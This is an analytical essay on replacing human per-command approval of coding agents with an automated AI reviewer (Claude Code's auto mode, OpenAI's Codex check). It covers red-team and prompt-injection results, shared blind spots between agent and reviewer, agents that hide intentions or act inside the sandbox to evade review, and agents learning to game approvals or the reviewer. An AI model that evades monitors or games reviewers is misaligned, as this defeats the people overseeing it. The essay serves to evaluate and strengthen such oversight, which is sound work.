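This comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flag 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. Serious harm would appear in 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto sessions. Auto mode would be more harmful per session if its sessions were flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, but Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different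 work.

Outside testers at Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking the automated check with synthetic examples, and their findings helped Anthropic strengthen it. The check's miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. In a set that Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, which suggests that the improvement was not just due to memorising answers.

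Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as a web page, contains hostile instructions. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude with the permission checks off, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The Codex results are better evidence that an automated check helps, because OpenAI's check cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%.

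Supporters can also argue that people should focus on high-stakes changes and on plans, which they already reject far more often than individual commands. Nobody has yet shown that users spend the time they save on reviewing these.

The main weakness in this case is that the seller designed or commissioned the comparisons and decided what to publish. Anthropic is less cautious in its announcement than in its documentation, where it warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

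Anthropic also supplies both the agent and the reviewer, which by default is another Claude model, Sonnet 5. Two models from one developer may misunderstand the same things. If they shared a misunderstanding in a tenth of harmful actions, and the reviewer missed all of those and 11% of the rest, it would miss about 20% in total. The experiment with paid testers could not measure this effect because Claude had not chosen the dangerous commands itself. Anthropic's smaller March test on real cases could measure it, and its miss rate of 17% was higher than 11%, though the difference could be chance.

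Recent versions let a customer choose the reviewing model, but Anthropic's example is an older Claude model. A customer who stops trusting Anthropic therefore has to replace both the agent and the reviewer. OpenAI's design has the same weakness. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer could be misled, and they warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

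People also see less of what the agent does. In OpenAI's snapshot, a user who would have seen 720 requests saw 3. Most of the rest were harmless and users would barely have read them, but even skimming requests gives people some idea of how an agent works, which helps them understand a fault later.

An organisation can recover some of this knowledge from the blocked actions, since each is a clue to how the agent goes wrong. Claude Code notifies the user of blocks and keeps a list of recent ones. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a blocked action. The company may learn more about the agent's faults by having an engineer read the list every week than it ever did from prompts. But if people ignore the notifications as they ignored the prompts, the agent could attempt the same dangerous action for months without anyone asking why.

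Giving up the prompt for ordinary commands is probably little or no loss, because it stopped so few of them. Organisations whose reviewers actually read each request have more to lose, as does anyone who needs a check that does not depend on the agent's developer.

### What would settle it

A good trial would randomly assign developers to manual approval or auto mode while they worked on their own code. Graders from outside the company, who did not know which mode each developer had used, would then count serious harms per session and per completed task. If harm occurred in one manual session in 1,000 and one automatic session in 2,000, the trial would need about 47,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each developer contributed many sessions. Few customers could run a trial that large, but Anthropic could, and the METR evaluators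 who now work inside the company could check it.

Two smaller tests would address the other objections. In the first, a rival developer's model would also review harmful actions that Claude actually proposed, to show how many faults Claude's own reviewer shares with the agent. In the second, testers would plant errors in plans and high-stakes changes before and after a team adopts auto mode, to show whether people make good use of the attention it frees. If people did not catch a larger share of these errors afterward, auto mode would have saved time without improving human oversight.

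### Careless approvals as training data

Poor oversight can also change the agent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if developers train it on approvals, it may learn to produce whatever tired people approve. This can happen whenever approval, which developers can measure, diverges from the correct and well-checked work they want.

Suppose reviewers approve 95% of good actions whether they are alert or tired, but approve 20% of bad ones when alert and 86% when tired. Suppose also that a more confident summary raises approval of a bad action by ten percentage points. Alert reviewers would then approve 30% of bad actions with confident summaries, still far below the 95% for good actions. Tired reviewers would approve 96%, so training on their approvals would slightly favor bad actions with confident summaries over good actions.

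Mitchell and colleagues do not test this loop. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its chatbot more flattering, shows that users' ratings can help push a model in a bad direction, but those users were rating a chatbot's answers, not approving an agent's actions. Researchers could test the loop directly by training two copies of an agent, one on raw approvals and one on approvals checked by independent experts, and comparing how often each gets a bad action past new reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether an agent's summaries become more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

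Automated review removes many of the careless approvals, which should weaken this loop. But if a developer trained its agent on the reviewer's verdicts, the agent could learn to get past the reviewer, creating a similar loop. OpenAI already monitors Codex for attempts to game its reviewer and stops the agent after repeated rejections.

### Output that makes slower review unaffordable

The second loop involves budgets. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who have adopted auto mode, its users produce about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic does not explain how it got this figure, and the people who chose auto mode may already have been faster. More pull requests also do not necessarily mean better software. Daniel Vaughan (2026) summarises a study of 1.02 million pull requests which found that faster AI-assisted review was not necessarily better.

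Still, organisations plan around the output they get. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, describes command-by-command review as "the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The robotics company Nuro has agents do research overnight and return finished changes by morning, which wouldn't work if someone had to stay awake to approve each command.

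In an invented example, a team of 20 developers drops manual approval, and its output rises from 100 changes a week to 125. Producing 125 with manual approval would take five more developers, at a total of $750,000 a year. The team then discovers that careful manual review would have prevented $900,000 of harm a year, so it should not have switched. But it has already promised customers the extra output, and going back would add a one-time cost of $300,000 in hiring, training and broken commitments. Returning to manual review would therefore cost $1.05 million in the first year, compared with $900,000 for staying. The return would pay for itself after two years, but a manager with a one-year budget would leave things as they are.

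Competition makes it harder to go back, because a team that slows down alone may lose customers to those that do not. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that pressures will reinforce each other like this on a larger scale, across whole economies. There is little direct evidence yet that companies are trapped this way, and defaults can still move back. In September Anthropic made some unattended runs of Claude Code start in auto mode, but a later version returned them to manual mode, which denies any action needing approval unless the customer has arranged for it.

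An organisation can keep a return to human approval feasible by not promising customers the extra output until it has tested the automated check with errors it planted itself. It can also have one team continue to approve high-stakes work manually, so that some staff still know how to do it and managers know what it costs.
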